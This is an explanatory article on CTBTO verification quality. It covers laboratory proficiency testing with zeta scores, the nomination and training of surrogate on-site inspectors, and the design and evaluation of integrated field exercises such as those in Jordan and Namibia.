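ζ = (reported value − reference value) / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the standard uncertainties of the reported value and the reference value. In an invented example, the reference value is 10.0 ± 0.3 and a laboratory reports 10.9 ± 0.4. The error is 0.9, the combined uncertainty is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, and the score is 1.8, which is within the usual limit of 2.

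That limit is common in laboratory testing. In one of its tests, the IAEA used a related score and rated results up to 2 as satisfactory, between 2 and 3 as questionable, and 3 or more as unsatisfactory. For xenon, Gohla and colleagues set the limit at 3. Even a laboratory that estimates its uncertainties perfectly will exceed 2 by chance about once in 22 results, but 3 only about once in 370. Because every round includes several nuclides, a limit of 2 would regularly fail good laboratories.

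A laboratory can improve its zeta score by claiming a large uncertainty. The xenon tests therefore also require the reported value to be within 20 percent of the reference value. The table shows how the two rules work together, again using invented reports and a reference value of 10.0 ± 0.3.

| Invented report | Zeta score | Difference from reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 ± 0.4 | 1.8 | 9% | Passes both |
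| 13.0 ± 2.0 | 1.5 | 30% | Too far from the reference |
| 11.2 ± 0.1 | 3.8 | 12% | Too confident |

A laboratory also must not miss a nuclide that is in the sample (a false negative) or report one that isn't (a false positive). In xenon work, a false positive can come from traces of an earlier sample left in the equipment, which analysts call the memory effect.

To get an A, a laboratory has to meet all four requirements for every major nuclide and for the ratios between them, which help to tell one source of xenon from another. Its stated uncertainty must also not be an outlier. A laboratory with one false positive can still get a B, but one with a single false negative gets a C at best, and an F if the missed nuclide was the only one in the sample. Penalizing a miss more than a false alarm seems right for this network, because a false alarm is likely to prompt a second look, while few people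 will go back to a sample that a laboratory has reported as clean.

After a poor result, the laboratory must take corrective action, and the Secretariat may review its certification. The Secretariat can also leave the laboratory out when distributing routine samples.

### What past rounds found

Rozmaric and colleagues report that 95 percent of the results laboratories reported in the particulate tests over the last ten years were passes. On its own, this figure could mean that the laboratories are good or that the tests are easy. It also counts individual results, so the failures could be spread evenly or come mostly from one or two laboratories.

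The xenon rounds are more informative because Gohla and colleagues published the grades. Six laboratories from the treaty's network and four from outside took part in four informal rounds in 2017 and 2018. Some laboratories received two grades in a round.

| Provisional grade | Network laboratories | Outside laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 4 |
| A− | 6 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 5 |

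The test was evidently hard enough that some laboratories could fail it, since two outside laboratories received all five of the Fs. The network's laboratories never did worse than a B. They did not miss any nuclides or report false ones. Their errors were in the amounts, which met the 20 percent rule in 94 percent of cases and the zeta limit in 98 percent.

The clean record on false positives covers only the isotopes that the organizers used. Robinson and Goodwin warn that unusual xenon isotopes can also cause false detections, and note that no comparison between laboratories had included one of them, xenon-127. They ran a small exercise to show that a comparison could include it.

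Repeated tests can also reveal faults too small to make a laboratory fail any single round. *Long-term verification of radionuclide laboratory gain and efficiency stability* describes how Foxe, Bowyer and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared their results over several rounds, found that their xenon-133 values were drifting slightly downwards, and updated the calibration.

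A test is also a useful check after a laboratory changes its equipment. Japan's laboratory replaced its ageing detector in January 2020 and had to work out how efficiently the new one registers gamma rays from samples of six shapes. *Operation of the Tokai Radionuclide Laboratory* (Kurihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2022) reports that the laboratory received the highest rating in the April 2021 test, which is decent evidence that it had worked out these efficiencies correctly.

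### Do laboratories try harder on a test?

One objection to these tests is that laboratory staff know when the Secretariat is testing them. Staff help plan the tests at meetings such as CTBTO's *Workshop for Radionuclide Laboratories* (2025). A test can also bring several samples at once, as *Throughput improvements for the U.S. Noble Gas Laboratory* (2019) mentions, so staff can easily tell it from routine work. A laboratory could give the test samples to its best analyst and repeat every measurement, then return to less careful work afterwards.

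One of the Secretariat's two ways of checking ordinary work is the surveillance assessment, a visit, by default every three years, to check that the laboratory still meets the certification requirements. The Secretariat has made about 70 visits in 20 years, including those for revalidation. It usually finds 10 to 20 things to correct, which typically takes the laboratory two to six months. The same laboratories pass the particulate tests 95 percent of the time, so the visits pick up problems that the tests don't, though some are presumably paperwork. In 2025 the Secretariat ran both a particulate and a xenon test and completed three assessments, in France, South Africa and the United Kingdom, whereas a three-year cycle for fourteen laboratories would require four or five assessments a year.

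The other is the flow of routine samples. Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues explain in *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme* that each certified particulate station typically sends one filter to a laboratory every three months, and each laboratory receives about 20 a year. The Secretariat picks the filter at random from the station's last 20, giving priority to those that contain man-made nuclides, and generally picks the laboratory at random too. It then compares the station's and the laboratory's measurements of beryllium-7, a natural nuclide that is always present in sufficient amounts. In 2023 and 2024, the two measurements agreed for 86.6 percent of these samples.

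This comparison mainly tests the stations, because the laboratory's figure serves as the reference. At one station, two filters came out 18 and 19 percent below the laboratory's values, and the results returned to normal after the station's detector was recalibrated. The comparison should also expose a careless laboratory, because its results would disagree with those of many stations. It is less useful for judging whether analysts can identify a rare nuclide, since everyone expects to find beryllium-7. A truly blind test would hide a prepared sample among the routine ones. A station operator would have to help, and the organizers would have to make sure nobody mistook the planted material for a real detection.

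The objection is weaker for the most important samples. If a filter appeared to contain debris from a nuclear explosion, the laboratory would presumably give it as much care as any test sample, so the Secretariat most needs to know how well the laboratory performs at its best. A more serious worry, which no proficiency test can rule out, is that a laboratory measures well and then reports something false because its government wants it to.

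The main protection is to use two laboratories. When the International Data Centre puts a filter in its highest category, the station cuts it in half. One half goes to the nearest laboratory and the other to one chosen at random. The state that hosts the station can exclude only up to a quarter of the certified laboratories, currently three of the 14, so it can't steer the sample to a friendly one. The comparison is rough, though, because radioactivity may be unevenly spread over a filter, leaving different amounts in the two halves. In 2023 and 2024, laboratory results agreed with the station's for only eight of the 15 high-priority samples, a group that can include drills with routine filters.

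## How inspectors are chosen and trained before they can inspect

A state has only a limited say in which laboratories examine its stations' filters, but it will have far more say over who searches its territory. Once the treaty is in force, each party may refuse inspectors by name without giving a reason. The treaty is not yet in force, so no state has accepted or refused anyone, and the people now in training are surrogate inspectors.

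### Naming and refusing inspectors

The rules are in Part II of the treaty's Protocol, published with the treaty (CTBTO, 2023). Once the treaty enters into force for a party, that party has 30 days to name the people it proposes as inspectors and give their qualifications and experience. The Director-General, who will head the permanent organization, can also propose members of its staff. Within 60 days of the treaty's entry into force, the organization sends all parties the full list. A party is treated as accepting everyone on the list unless it objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging receipt.

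A state's refusal of an inspector applies only in places under that state's control, so the inspector can still work elsewhere. A party can also object to someone it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect after 30 days. Once the Director-General has notified a state of an inspection, that state can no longer seek to remove anyone named in the mandate. It can still refuse many people in advance. The Protocol requires each party to accept a sufficient number of inspectors but gives no figure. If refusals leave too few, the Director-General can only refer the problem to the Executive Council, a body of member states.

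The Director-General chooses each team from the list. A team may have at most 40 members in the country at a time, except during drilling, and no member may be a national of the inspected state or of the state that requested the inspection.

If everyone uses the full time allowed, the first list of inspectors is not settled until about 90 days after the treaty enters into force. A party can request an inspection from the first day, but the listing rules do not cover requests made before the list is settled.

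The Protocol also requires every listed inspector to receive training. According to CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training*, the 1996 resolution that created the Preparatory Commission required it to have a training programme ready by the time the treaty enters into force, and work on one began in early 1997.

A surrogate inspector has no right to become a real one. Their government would have to nominate them again, and other governments could refuse them. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty, so they cannot nominate trainees now. Once they ratify it, they would have the same right as other governments to refuse inspectors, and the list would include few or none of their own nationals.

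### From nomination to the field

Unlike the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the CTBTO does not employ permanent inspectors, as its *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors* explained in 2016. It relies on a roster of experts from its member states who can join an inspection at short notice. Most of these experts presumably have full-time jobs elsewhere.

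Only a government can nominate a candidate for inspector training, by sending the person's name to CTBTO in Vienna in a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter. For the 2016 intake, CTBTO's *Announcement Third OSI Training Cycle* also asked for a personal history, a table of the candidate's competences and a commitment to be available for the whole programme. Candidates needed expertise in a relevant field, such as seismology or environmental sampling, perfect English and a willingness to work in harsh, remote places.

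In the current programme, trainees start with four introductory courses, which cover what every inspector needs, whatever their speciality. CTBTO's *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme* describes the first two, which ran back to back in Austria in autumn 2023.

The opening course lasted six days. Trainees learned to navigate, use the radios, take environmental samples and measure gamma radiation, and they role-played negotiations over access. On the second-to-last day, instructors gave them a scenario and left them to plan a mission, choose the equipment and divide up the tasks. The teams then went from a base in Seibersdorf to a nearby army site, where they took samples, recorded what they saw and negotiated with an instructor playing the inspected state's representative.

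The second course, on health, safety and security, had 77 trainees from 37 states. They practised helicopter safety in a simulator, received mine-awareness training and collected samples in an area that the instructors treated as radioactive. A powder that glows under ultraviolet light then showed how much "contamination" they had carried out with them. In the final exercise they also had to record who had handled each sample and turn in their tablets and memory cards on return, because careless handling could give an inspected state grounds to dispute a valid measurement.

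The third course covers setting up and running a field base. The CTBTO reports that the 28 trainees who took it in April 2025 built part of one. The fourth course covers visual observation and radionuclide techniques.

After that, trainees specialize according to their expertise and their expected role on a team. An inspection can use up to 17 techniques, according to the CTBTO. A seismologist would probably concentrate on finding aftershocks, the small tremors that can follow an underground explosion and help to locate it. In 2025, 15 people took a seven-week online course in analysing recordings of these tremors, with assignments on cloud-based computers. The Secretariat also held eight small-group sessions that year, where a total of 45 experts practised with the instruments.

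Trainees then combine the techniques in an advanced course. At the course in South Africa for an earlier intake, field teams surveyed several search zones with ground-penetrating radar and went through decontamination before re-entering their base. People who complete the training join the roster and stay on it as long as their government keeps them designated, they refresh their skills and they remain physically fit.

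### Why the training model changed

The Secretariat used to train people in cycles, in which one group started together and took a series of courses over several years. Early advanced courses were shortened trials that CTBTO used to find out what a full course should contain. The first two cycles produced more than 100 surrogate inspectors.

The third training cycle opened in Slovakia in October 2016. According to CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Introductory Course kicks off third training cycle*, it was meant to add at least 50 people to the roster and refresh the skills of the 100 already on it. The cycle was due to last three and a half years, but the pandemic delayed the last course until May 2021. In its annual report for 2021, CTBTO (2023) says the cycle's main purpose was to develop and validate the courses to be used after the treaty enters into force. Seventy-four experts from 42 states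 reviewed the results online in June 2021 and looked for gaps.

The linear training programme replaced the earlier training cycles. Its courses come in a fixed order, and new people can join partway through by taking a regional introductory course, held every two years. The programme also includes refresher training. Trainees learn much of the theory online before they travel, which leaves more time in Austria for practice. The programme suits an organization that cannot know when it will need inspectors. Under the old model, a government that found a good candidate just after a cycle had started might wait years for the next one, and one postponed course delayed the whole group.

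The Secretariat's training staff also expected the new model to work better and cost less. Ontal, Gonzalez and Boitsova (2023), in *Analysis of On-site Inspection Training Programmes and Methods*, compared online and in-person teaching on criteria such as flexibility, practical skills and how many people each can train. They estimated that a better mix of the two would make the programme 10 to 15 percent more effective on average. The evidence is thin because the people running the programme did the assessment, and their early check relied on one refresher course with 14 participants, a figure given in the CTBTO's report for 2022 (CTBTO, 2023).

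The linear programme has been slow to add to the roster. At the end of 2025 it had 96 trainees, but all 140 roster members came from the three earlier cycles, the last of which began in 2016. The two groups together represented 74 states.

### The yearly refresher

Roster members now have to requalify every year. From October to December 2025, the Secretariat listed all of them as "pending refresher". To become "rostered" again, each had to pass two timed assessments drawn from the introductory block and the advanced course.

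This rule for inspectors is stricter than the one for monitoring stations, which need revalidation only after a significant change. The difference makes sense because a station's daily data can reveal a fault, while nobody might notice that an inspector has forgotten a procedure until an inspection.

But the assessments cover only part of the job, since someone could know the sampling procedure by heart and still contaminate a sample. *Enhancing On-Site Inspection Training through Online and Computer-Based Training* (Gonzalez, Solomons and Wangari) describes the refresher as a way to confirm that people are ready for hands-on training, which is a lower bar than being ready for an inspection.

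Trainees rated the online tools 4.65 out of 5 for effectiveness on average, according to the same source. Such ratings show that people found the material useful, which matters when busy volunteers have to be persuaded to log in, but they are poor evidence of skill. The share of trainees who pass the refresher at the first attempt would be more informative, and a comparison of trainees' scores with their later work in the field would be better still.

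### Preparing team leaders

Team leaders need skills that other inspectors can largely do without. On arrival, the leader must present the inspection mandate and an initial plan to the inspected state. The state's officials may check the team's equipment, but they can exclude only items that the organization has not approved and certified or that fall outside the mandate. The two sides must also agree on where the team will be based, since a bad choice could mean hours of driving every day.

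In June 2025, 13 trainees from ten states practised this work for four days in Vienna. CTBTO's *Strengthening On-site Inspection Leadership* describes how they negotiated with people playing officials of the inspected state over the site of the base, logistical support and the first inspection activities. The instructors exposed them to several negotiating styles.

The trainees also drafted the three reports the treaty requires: a progress report, a document of preliminary findings and the inspection report. The last part of the course included handing the preliminary findings to the inspected state. Reporting deserves this attention because governments judge compliance, and most will know the inspection only through the team's reports.

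The leaders and deputies chosen for the Namibia exercise then attended a two-day programme in London on making decisions and dealing with the other parties, followed by online mentoring in September and December. An earlier group of 24 surrogate inspectors from 12 states took an online leadership course in 2021, along with staff who were due to lead the coming build-up exercises. The Secretariat had already postponed those exercises from 2020 because of the pandemic, and it later cancelled them, so the group had no team to lead.

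### What one person can prove alone

No single test covers an inspector's whole job the way a proficiency test covers a laboratory's, because inspectors can do much of their work only as a team. The table shows which part of the Secretariat's training covers each ability an inspector needs.

| Ability | Where trainees practise or prove it | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rules and procedures | Timed online assessments | One person |
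| Analysing data with inspection software | Online assignments | One person |
| Using instruments and taking samples | Practical sessions | One person or a small group |
| Carrying out one mission | Exercise at the end of a course | A field team |
| Deciding where to search next | Data management course, then field exercises | Several teams and their leaders |
| Running an entire inspection | Integrated field exercise | The whole inspection team |

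The first three abilities are fairly easy to test, because an instructor can give everyone the same recording or radioactive source and compare the answers. Scoring each person fairly on a mission is harder, because a strong navigator can make up for a weak one who would have failed alone.

Deciding where to search next depends on several groups. In November 2025, 23 trainees spent five days practising the full sequence of planning missions, allocating people and equipment, carrying out field work, writing technical reports and using the results to update the search. A seismologist who locates an aftershock correctly would pass an individual test, but the result is of little use if it reaches the planners after they have sent the sampling team elsewhere.

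The integrated field exercise is the most advanced training available and the only one that combines nearly all of this over a period of weeks. But it is still artificial. De Silva (2025) notes in *Bridging the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* that organizers can choose the site and make arrangements well in advance, and that the prepared events they add to the scenario partly redirect the team's attention.

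### Skill, geography and people who leave

Under the Protocol, nominations are based on expertise and experience. In practice, governments decide whom to nominate, so an excellent specialist cannot be nominated if their government takes no interest in the treaty. Candidates must also have perfect English, which further reduces the number who qualify. Seventy-four states, about two in five of those that have signed the treaty, have someone in training or on the roster.

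Choosing inspectors purely by skill would probably draw them from far fewer countries. The instruments for measuring radioactive argon or xenon in the field are rare, and so are people with years of experience using them. The states that have tested nuclear weapons probably know most about what a test leaves behind, but they are likely to be on one side of a dispute.

If the United States requested an inspection in Russia, Americans and Russians could not join the team. Russia might also have refused every inspector from a NATO country in advance. The Director-General would need to find up to 40 people with the right mix of skills among the remaining inspectors, for an inspection that could last 130 days. Forty people are more than a quarter of today's roster, and some people on the roster would be ill or unable to leave their jobs. A roster with its best radionuclide experts in three or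 four allied countries could fail completely in such a case, even if its members were the most skilled in the world.

Geography therefore matters for more than fairness, but course places are limited, and a place given to a beginner from a new country is one that an experienced specialist cannot use. Regional introductory courses help by finding candidates before they take up a place in the main programme. A sensible test of the balance would be to remove the nationals of two rival states and their allies from the roster and check whether every technique still had enough qualified people, which a count of the countries represented would not show.

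Keeping trained people is at least as hard as finding them. The CTBTO's training page, written after the third cycle ended, lists about 170 people on the roster, compared with 140 at the end of 2025. The two figures may count people differently, but a loss of about 30 would be unsurprising, since people retire, change jobs or lose their government's support.

When the Secretariat loses an experienced inspector, it loses a team member who could also teach others or play the inspected state in exercises. According to CTBTO, surrogate inspectors from the first two cycles coached those in the third, and others from the first two trained to play the inspected state before the 2024 build-up exercise.

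Long gaps between exercises make this worse. No integrated field exercise took place between Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026, so the third cycle began and ended without one. During the pandemic the Secretariat kept people involved with webinars, and in 2022 it remotely trained 155 surrogate inspectors in the software they use to manage equipment and data. Online training can preserve knowledge of procedures and software, but it does much less to maintain a team's ability to work together under pressure. Even when an exercise does take place, a team of 40 can include only a small part of the roster and trainees.

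Inspectors would benefit from smaller, more frequent practice. De Silva (2025), in *Necessity of a prototype test-site for optimization of OSI training*, argues for alternatives such as a prototype test site, because integrated exercises cannot cover every environment and scenario inspectors might face. If such a site were permanent, small teams could also train there in the years between the large exercises, when many surrogate inspectors now have little to do beyond online courses.

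## How a field exercise is built and judged

The organizers of a field exercise have no real on-site inspection to copy, so they work from the treaty's rules, which set out who may order an inspection, how quickly the inspectors must arrive and what they may do once there. They then add a dispute between invented states, clues on the ground and people to play each side.

### From a request to an inspection

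An inspection begins when one party accuses another. The accuser sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council, which will have 51 member states. The accuser may rely on data from the monitoring network, its own technical sources, such as satellites, or both. It has to estimate where and when the event happened and propose boundaries for the search. The treaty text published by the CTBTO then sets a tight timetable.

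| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Director-General passes the request to the accused state | 6 hours after receiving it |
| Accused state explains the event | 72 hours after the Director-General asks |
| Executive Council votes | 96 hours after receiving the request |
| Inspectors arrive in the country | 6 days after the Council received the request |
| Inspectors start work in the area | 72 hours after arrival |
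| Inspectors submit a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| Inspection ends | 60 days after approval, or up to 130 with an extension |

At least 30 members must vote for the inspection, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The accuser and the accused can join the debate but cannot vote. The Council can penalize a frivolous request by charging the accuser for the preparations or suspending its right to make more requests.

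The six days run from the Council's receipt of the request, not from its vote. If the Council takes the full 96 hours, the team has two days left to reach the country. The Secretariat therefore has to start preparing before anyone knows whether the inspection will go ahead. After arriving, the team may need another three days to begin work, which leaves about 20 days before its progress report is due.

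Inspectors have to hurry because the evidence fades. In *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015), Mackby, who observed the Jordan exercise, explains that aftershocks soon die away and that xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days, so less than 4 percent of it is left after 25 days. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the ground, has a half-life of 35 days, so about 60 percent of it is left after the same period.

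The search area must be continuous, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across. An area of the maximum size works out to 25 square kilometres per inspector when the maximum of 40 inspectors are in the country.

### From cameras to drills

The treaty tells inspectors to begin with the least intrusive methods wherever possible and to go further only as they need to.

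| Stage | Methods available |
|---|---|
| Until the progress report | Visual observation, photography and infrared imaging, radiation measurements, environmental samples, seismometers that listen for aftershocks |
| After the progress report, unless the Council stops the inspection | All of these, plus ground-penetrating radar, active seismic surveys, and magnetic, gravity and electrical measurements |
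| After a separate Council vote | Drilling for radioactive samples |

The inspection continues after the progress report unless at least 26 members, a majority of the full Council, vote within 72 hours to end it. Drilling and an extension of up to 70 days each need 26 votes in favour too. Stopping an inspection therefore takes more members than preventing one, which 22 can do by not voting for it.

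The inspectors have a right to one flight over the area, for up to 12 hours in total, with binoculars, cameras and position-finding equipment. They need the inspected state's consent for any further flight, and they may use infrared, gamma-ray or magnetic instruments from the air only on those further flights. A state that wants to slow the search can therefore block some of the quickest methods without breaking any rule.

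### How the team decides where to look

Forty people cannot examine 1,000 square kilometres closely, so they follow a procedure that the Secretariat calls search logic. According to the CTBTO, the team divides the area into search zones and writes down questions about each one. It then designs missions to answer the questions, ranks the missions and assigns people and equipment. The team uses the findings to write new questions or to drop a zone. A 2017 conference poster, *the On-site Inspection (OSI) Concept of Operations*, describes the aim as making these decisions "as factually and data driven as possible".

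Inspectors can narrow the search by checking early for aftershocks or the collapse of an underground cavity. *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* (Gestermann, Sick and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team in Jordan set out seismometers in groups of four, each about 100 metres across. The team wanted to record tremors as weak as magnitude −2, far too small for anyone to feel.

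Later questions are more specific. In Jordan, one field team found a short new road that ended at a locked door in a hillside. To find out whether there was a tunnel behind it, the inspectors asked to sample air from behind the door and, once the rules allowed, measured gravity on the slope above, because gravity is slightly weaker above a hollow space.

Deciding when to give up on a zone is harder. Mackby points out that a well-contained explosion may leak no detectable radioactivity, so a clean sample does not rule out an explosion where it was taken. The team has to judge, without a formula, whether another day in the zone is worth more than a day somewhere else.

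### Managed access

Under the treaty's "managed access" rules, the inspected state must let the team do its job but may protect secrets unrelated to nuclear testing. For example, it may cover sensitive equipment or insist that a radiation detector show only whether it finds the kinds of radiation relevant to the inspection.

The inspected state may also declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, which is 5 percent of the largest permitted inspection area. Inspectors may place instruments up to the boundary of a site and observe any open areas inside. If they show convincingly that they cannot do their work from the boundary, the state must admit a few of them for specific tasks. Inspectors may not enter buildings until after the progress report, unless a building is the only way into a mine or cavern.

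The inspected state has the final decision on access, but if it refuses, it must make every reasonable effort to show its innocence in some other way. The inspection report has to describe how much access the state gave, and the Council then decides how to interpret a refusal. A state need not reveal a restricted site until the team asks to enter it. The players in Jordan declared one at a quarry soon after the inspectors took an interest in it, which the rules allowed, although the timing was not reassuring.

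The rules also let the inspected state examine every photograph and measurement, and keep part of every sample. The inspectors should analyse samples on site if they can, and any they send abroad must go to at least two laboratories. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) describes a computer system with one area for receiving data from the field and a separate one for the team's analysis.

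### A manual that is still a draft

The treaty leaves the detailed procedures to an operational manual, which the Executive Council will have to approve. Work on the manual began at the end of March 1999 and continues. Exercises contribute to it: after one in 2012, the leader of the inspected state's team recommended that, under the manual, both sides work on several tasks at once when the inspectors arrive, so that equipment checks can start as early as possible.

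Organizers can't prepare an exercise around a text that keeps changing. The Secretariat therefore kept the version for the 2026 exercise in Namibia unchanged while it continued to support the states' work on the main draft. Otherwise, inspectors might have trained under one rule and found the evaluators applying another. The drawback is that an exercise may test a procedure the states have already improved.

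The manual also has to agree with the Secretariat's working instructions. In November 2025, ten experts from eight states met to make the first systematic comparison of the two.

### Writing the case

Gordon MacLeod, who managed the Jordan exercise, told Oleson (*On-site inspections*, 2015) that planners first ask what the monitoring network would detect from a real nuclear test. They then work backwards to the conditions inspectors should find on the ground.

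An external task force does most of the work on the exercise scenario. Summers and Bramnik explain in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* that the Secretariat invited experts from selected signatory states to join the task force for the Namibia exercise. The scenario has to be scientifically credible, its events have to follow one another logically, and it has to be interesting enough to keep experts working hard for weeks. Other specialists review it before it becomes final.

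The task force for Jordan started two years before the exercise and considered 150 possible locations. Its senior experts came from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and several had worked on nuclear testing for years. Such experience matters because the details of the scenario must be consistent. A good inspector would notice if the mixture of xenon isotopes pointed to an explosion a week before the seismic signal.

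Every exercise scenario has to assume that the treaty is in force. In the scenario for the Jordan exercise, it had been in force for six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*. CTBTO describes another exercise, for the Secretariat's senior managers, in which the treaty had been in force for three years when the state of Begonia accused its neighbour Dorne.

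The planners then put evidence in place. *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the task force for Jordan buried pipes and borehole casings for the geophysical instruments to find. Inspectors could also look from the air for freshly exposed ground and imported material. According to Mackby, the organizers set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals. They also added radioactive noble gases to some samples before the field laboratory analysed them, so the team could find radioactive evidence without anyone contaminating the landscape. Robert Floyd told Kommersant that in Namibia an international group placed physical evidence and other objects in the area, without using nuclear material or affecting nature.

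A fair case also needs plausible innocent explanations for the evidence. In the Jordan exercise, the accused state, Maridia, lay in an earthquake zone and blamed the xenon on a plant making medical isotopes. When inspectors found radioactive iodine, Maridia attributed it to a spill during a groundwater study. The 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan did not need planted false leads because it took place on a former Soviet test site, where old boreholes and contamination could be mistaken for new evidence.

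Finally, the planners write a model timeline that predicts what the inspectors will do, and they prepare the data that each technique may need. A Secretariat planner described such a timeline in 2012 as part screenplay and part director's notes.

### The players

In Jordan, representatives of five groups accompanied each field team, and each group had its own colour.

| Group | Task | Colour in Jordan |
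|---|---|---|
| Inspection team | Searches the area and reports what it finds | Light blue |
| Inspected state | Accompanies the inspectors, negotiates access and protects secrets | Red |
| Control team | Keeps the exercise within the scenario and adds events | Bright blue |
| Evaluation team | Observes and records performance | Green |
| Management team | Runs the exercise | Black |

Other players represent the accusing state. In an April 2012 exercise described by the CTBTO, a representative of Equilibria delivered a formal request accusing Forestia. The accusing state may ask to send an observer with the inspectors. In the Kazakhstan exercise, the inspected state, Arcania, refused the observer, which the treaty permits as long as the inspection report records the refusal.

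Playing the inspected state well takes skill. Johnson (2008), in *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania*, describes how Arcania's officials banned flights over one large area and allowed only low flights over another. They pointed out, correctly, that the treaty entitled the inspectors to a single overflight. When the equipment reached the camp after dark, an Arcanian official went through the containers and found many broken seals. Johnson notes that the Arcanians might be protecting unrelated secrets rather than hiding a nuclear test. The inspectors therefore had to get past the obstruction without treating it as proof of guilt.

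The control team can add events, which the planners call injects. Summers and Bramnik say these speed up, disturb or otherwise steer the inspectors' work. In the 2012 exercises, journalists ambushed the inspectors, and invented press clippings then reported what the inspectors had said. An inject can also correct an exercise that has gone off course, for example by giving the inspectors new information when they have settled on the wrong valley.

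Organizers want "free play", in which the inspectors make their own decisions and deal with the consequences, so the control team shouldn't steer them too much. But organizers also want to try out as many techniques as possible, and a clever team might solve the case in a week using only three. The planners of a 2013 exercise tried to write a scenario that would create a need for each instrument, so that the control team would rarely have to intervene. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the scenario's writers correctly predicting how the inspectors will think.

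### Keeping the answer secret

According to Mackby, only the control team, which included people who had worked on the Jordan scenario, knew it in advance. The people playing Maridia apparently had to defend their country without knowing whether it was guilty. This is quite realistic, since a government that had secretly tested a bomb might well not tell the officials it sent to meet the inspectors.

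The arrangement relies heavily on discretion, because the control team travels with the inspectors every day and could give something away with a glance or a pause. Secretariat staff were to make up about a third of the roughly 250 participants in Namibia, so some of the players work for the organization that planned the exercise. After a 2012 exercise, participants listed keeping the inspectors separate from everyone else as an issue for later exercises.

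Even if nobody leaks the scenario, inspectors can guess that there is something to find, because organizers would hardly spend years and millions of dollars on an exercise at an empty site. Inspectors in a real case couldn't assume this. An occasional exercise in which the suspicious event was an earthquake would test whether a team can avoid mistaking ordinary disturbed ground for evidence of a nuclear test. It would also make guessing less useful in later exercises.

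### How evaluators judge an exercise

Evaluators prepare their questions before the exercise begins. The plan for the exercises leading up to Jordan, described in Sweeney's report, had one concept paper for the whole series and a separate framework for each exercise. Four broad questions guided the plan: how much progress the organization had made, how well prepared it was for an inspection, what gaps in capability and training remained, and whether the series of exercises was a good way to test these things.

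The evaluators used data collection guides to turn these broad questions into things an observer could see, and their plan called for definitions of words such as "timely" and "effective". Without these definitions, one evaluator might praise a base camp for being ready in two days while another marked it as late. Settling the definitions beforehand also stops the organizers from choosing a flattering standard once they know the result.

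External evaluators watch the exercise and enter their observations in the Evaluation Information Management System. The participants then give their own views. After the exercise in Jordan, the Secretariat planned two workshops to compare the two sets of observations. It expected about 100 experts from 30 countries at the first, according to CTBTO's *On-site inspection workshop in Israel to evaluate IFE14* (2015). The findings were to go into an action plan for the signatory states by the end of 2015.

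The Secretariat also evaluates experiments at the International Data Centre. For the 2024 Experiment, Australia, Bolivia, Egypt, Italy, Mauritania and Spain each nominated one expert to judge how well the functions under test had worked. The six experts used an information acquisition plan to manage their input. The Secretariat then gave the evaluation report and the framework behind it to Working Group B, the signatory states' technical experts. Governments could therefore check whether the evaluators had asked the right questions, as well as what they had concluded.

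None of the six states has nuclear weapons, and Egypt has not ratified the treaty, so the panel did not consist only of the treaty's firmest supporters. It was still less independent than it looks, because although outside evaluators make the judgments, the organization being examined has a large part in deciding what they assess. The Secretariat maintains the tools they use and has been designing the framework for judging the Namibia exercise.

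The Secretariat prioritized the lessons from the evaluation of its first 2012 exercise, based partly on whether it could fix each problem before the exercise in Jordan. It now tracks the findings of its 2024 build-up exercise, a smaller rehearsal for the exercise in Namibia, until it has dealt with each one.

### Simulated traces

Adding xenon to a sample at the base tests the laboratory but not the fieldwork before it. If a crew sealed a sampling tube badly and outside air leaked in, the sample could still test positive once the organizers had added the gas. The control team could withhold the gas from a badly taken sample, but only if somebody noticed the mistake.

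Scenario writers and inspectors draw on the same science, so an exercise can miss errors they share. Suppose both overestimate how quickly gas rises through a certain kind of rock. The writers will simulate gas at the surface on day ten, and the inspectors will look for it then and find it. In a real inspection, the same team might sample too early and find nothing.

The organizers reply that they start from what a real test would look like, and their choice of experts supports this. Much of an exercise is also real. Gestermann and colleagues acknowledge that earlier practice in Austria and Hungary had not prepared the seismic team for Jordan's mountains. Rodents there gnawed through cables almost every day, and some data were lost. Floyd similarly said of Namibia that planners who work only on paper cannot foresee everything. An exercise is therefore good evidence about logistics, negotiation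 and teamwork, but much weaker evidence about whether the instruments would detect a real, well-hidden explosion.

### Shortened time

A full inspection can last 130 days, but the exercise in Jordan lasted 30. The organizers cut its first stage from 25 days to ten, and participants worked 12 to 14 hours a day. Charles Carrigan, a physicist who played a Maridian official, regretted that the inspectors had so little time to use their many techniques. Matjaz Prah, who led the inspectors in a September 2012 exercise, complained that the schedule was heavily compressed and the ground rules were unclear.

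Shortening an exercise makes some things harder and others easier. Inspectors have less time to search, so a team that succeeds in 30 days might do better in 60. But inspectors don't have to keep generators running for four months or hand over to replacements halfway through, and they can work at a pace that nobody could keep up for a whole inspection.

The start of an inspection is especially hard to imitate. Organizers have to choose participants, arrange visas and ship equipment long in advance, so an integrated exercise cannot show whether the Secretariat could do all this in six days. Such an exercise also does not test the Council's decision. In Jordan, play began after the supposed vote, and nobody announced how many members had voted for the inspection.

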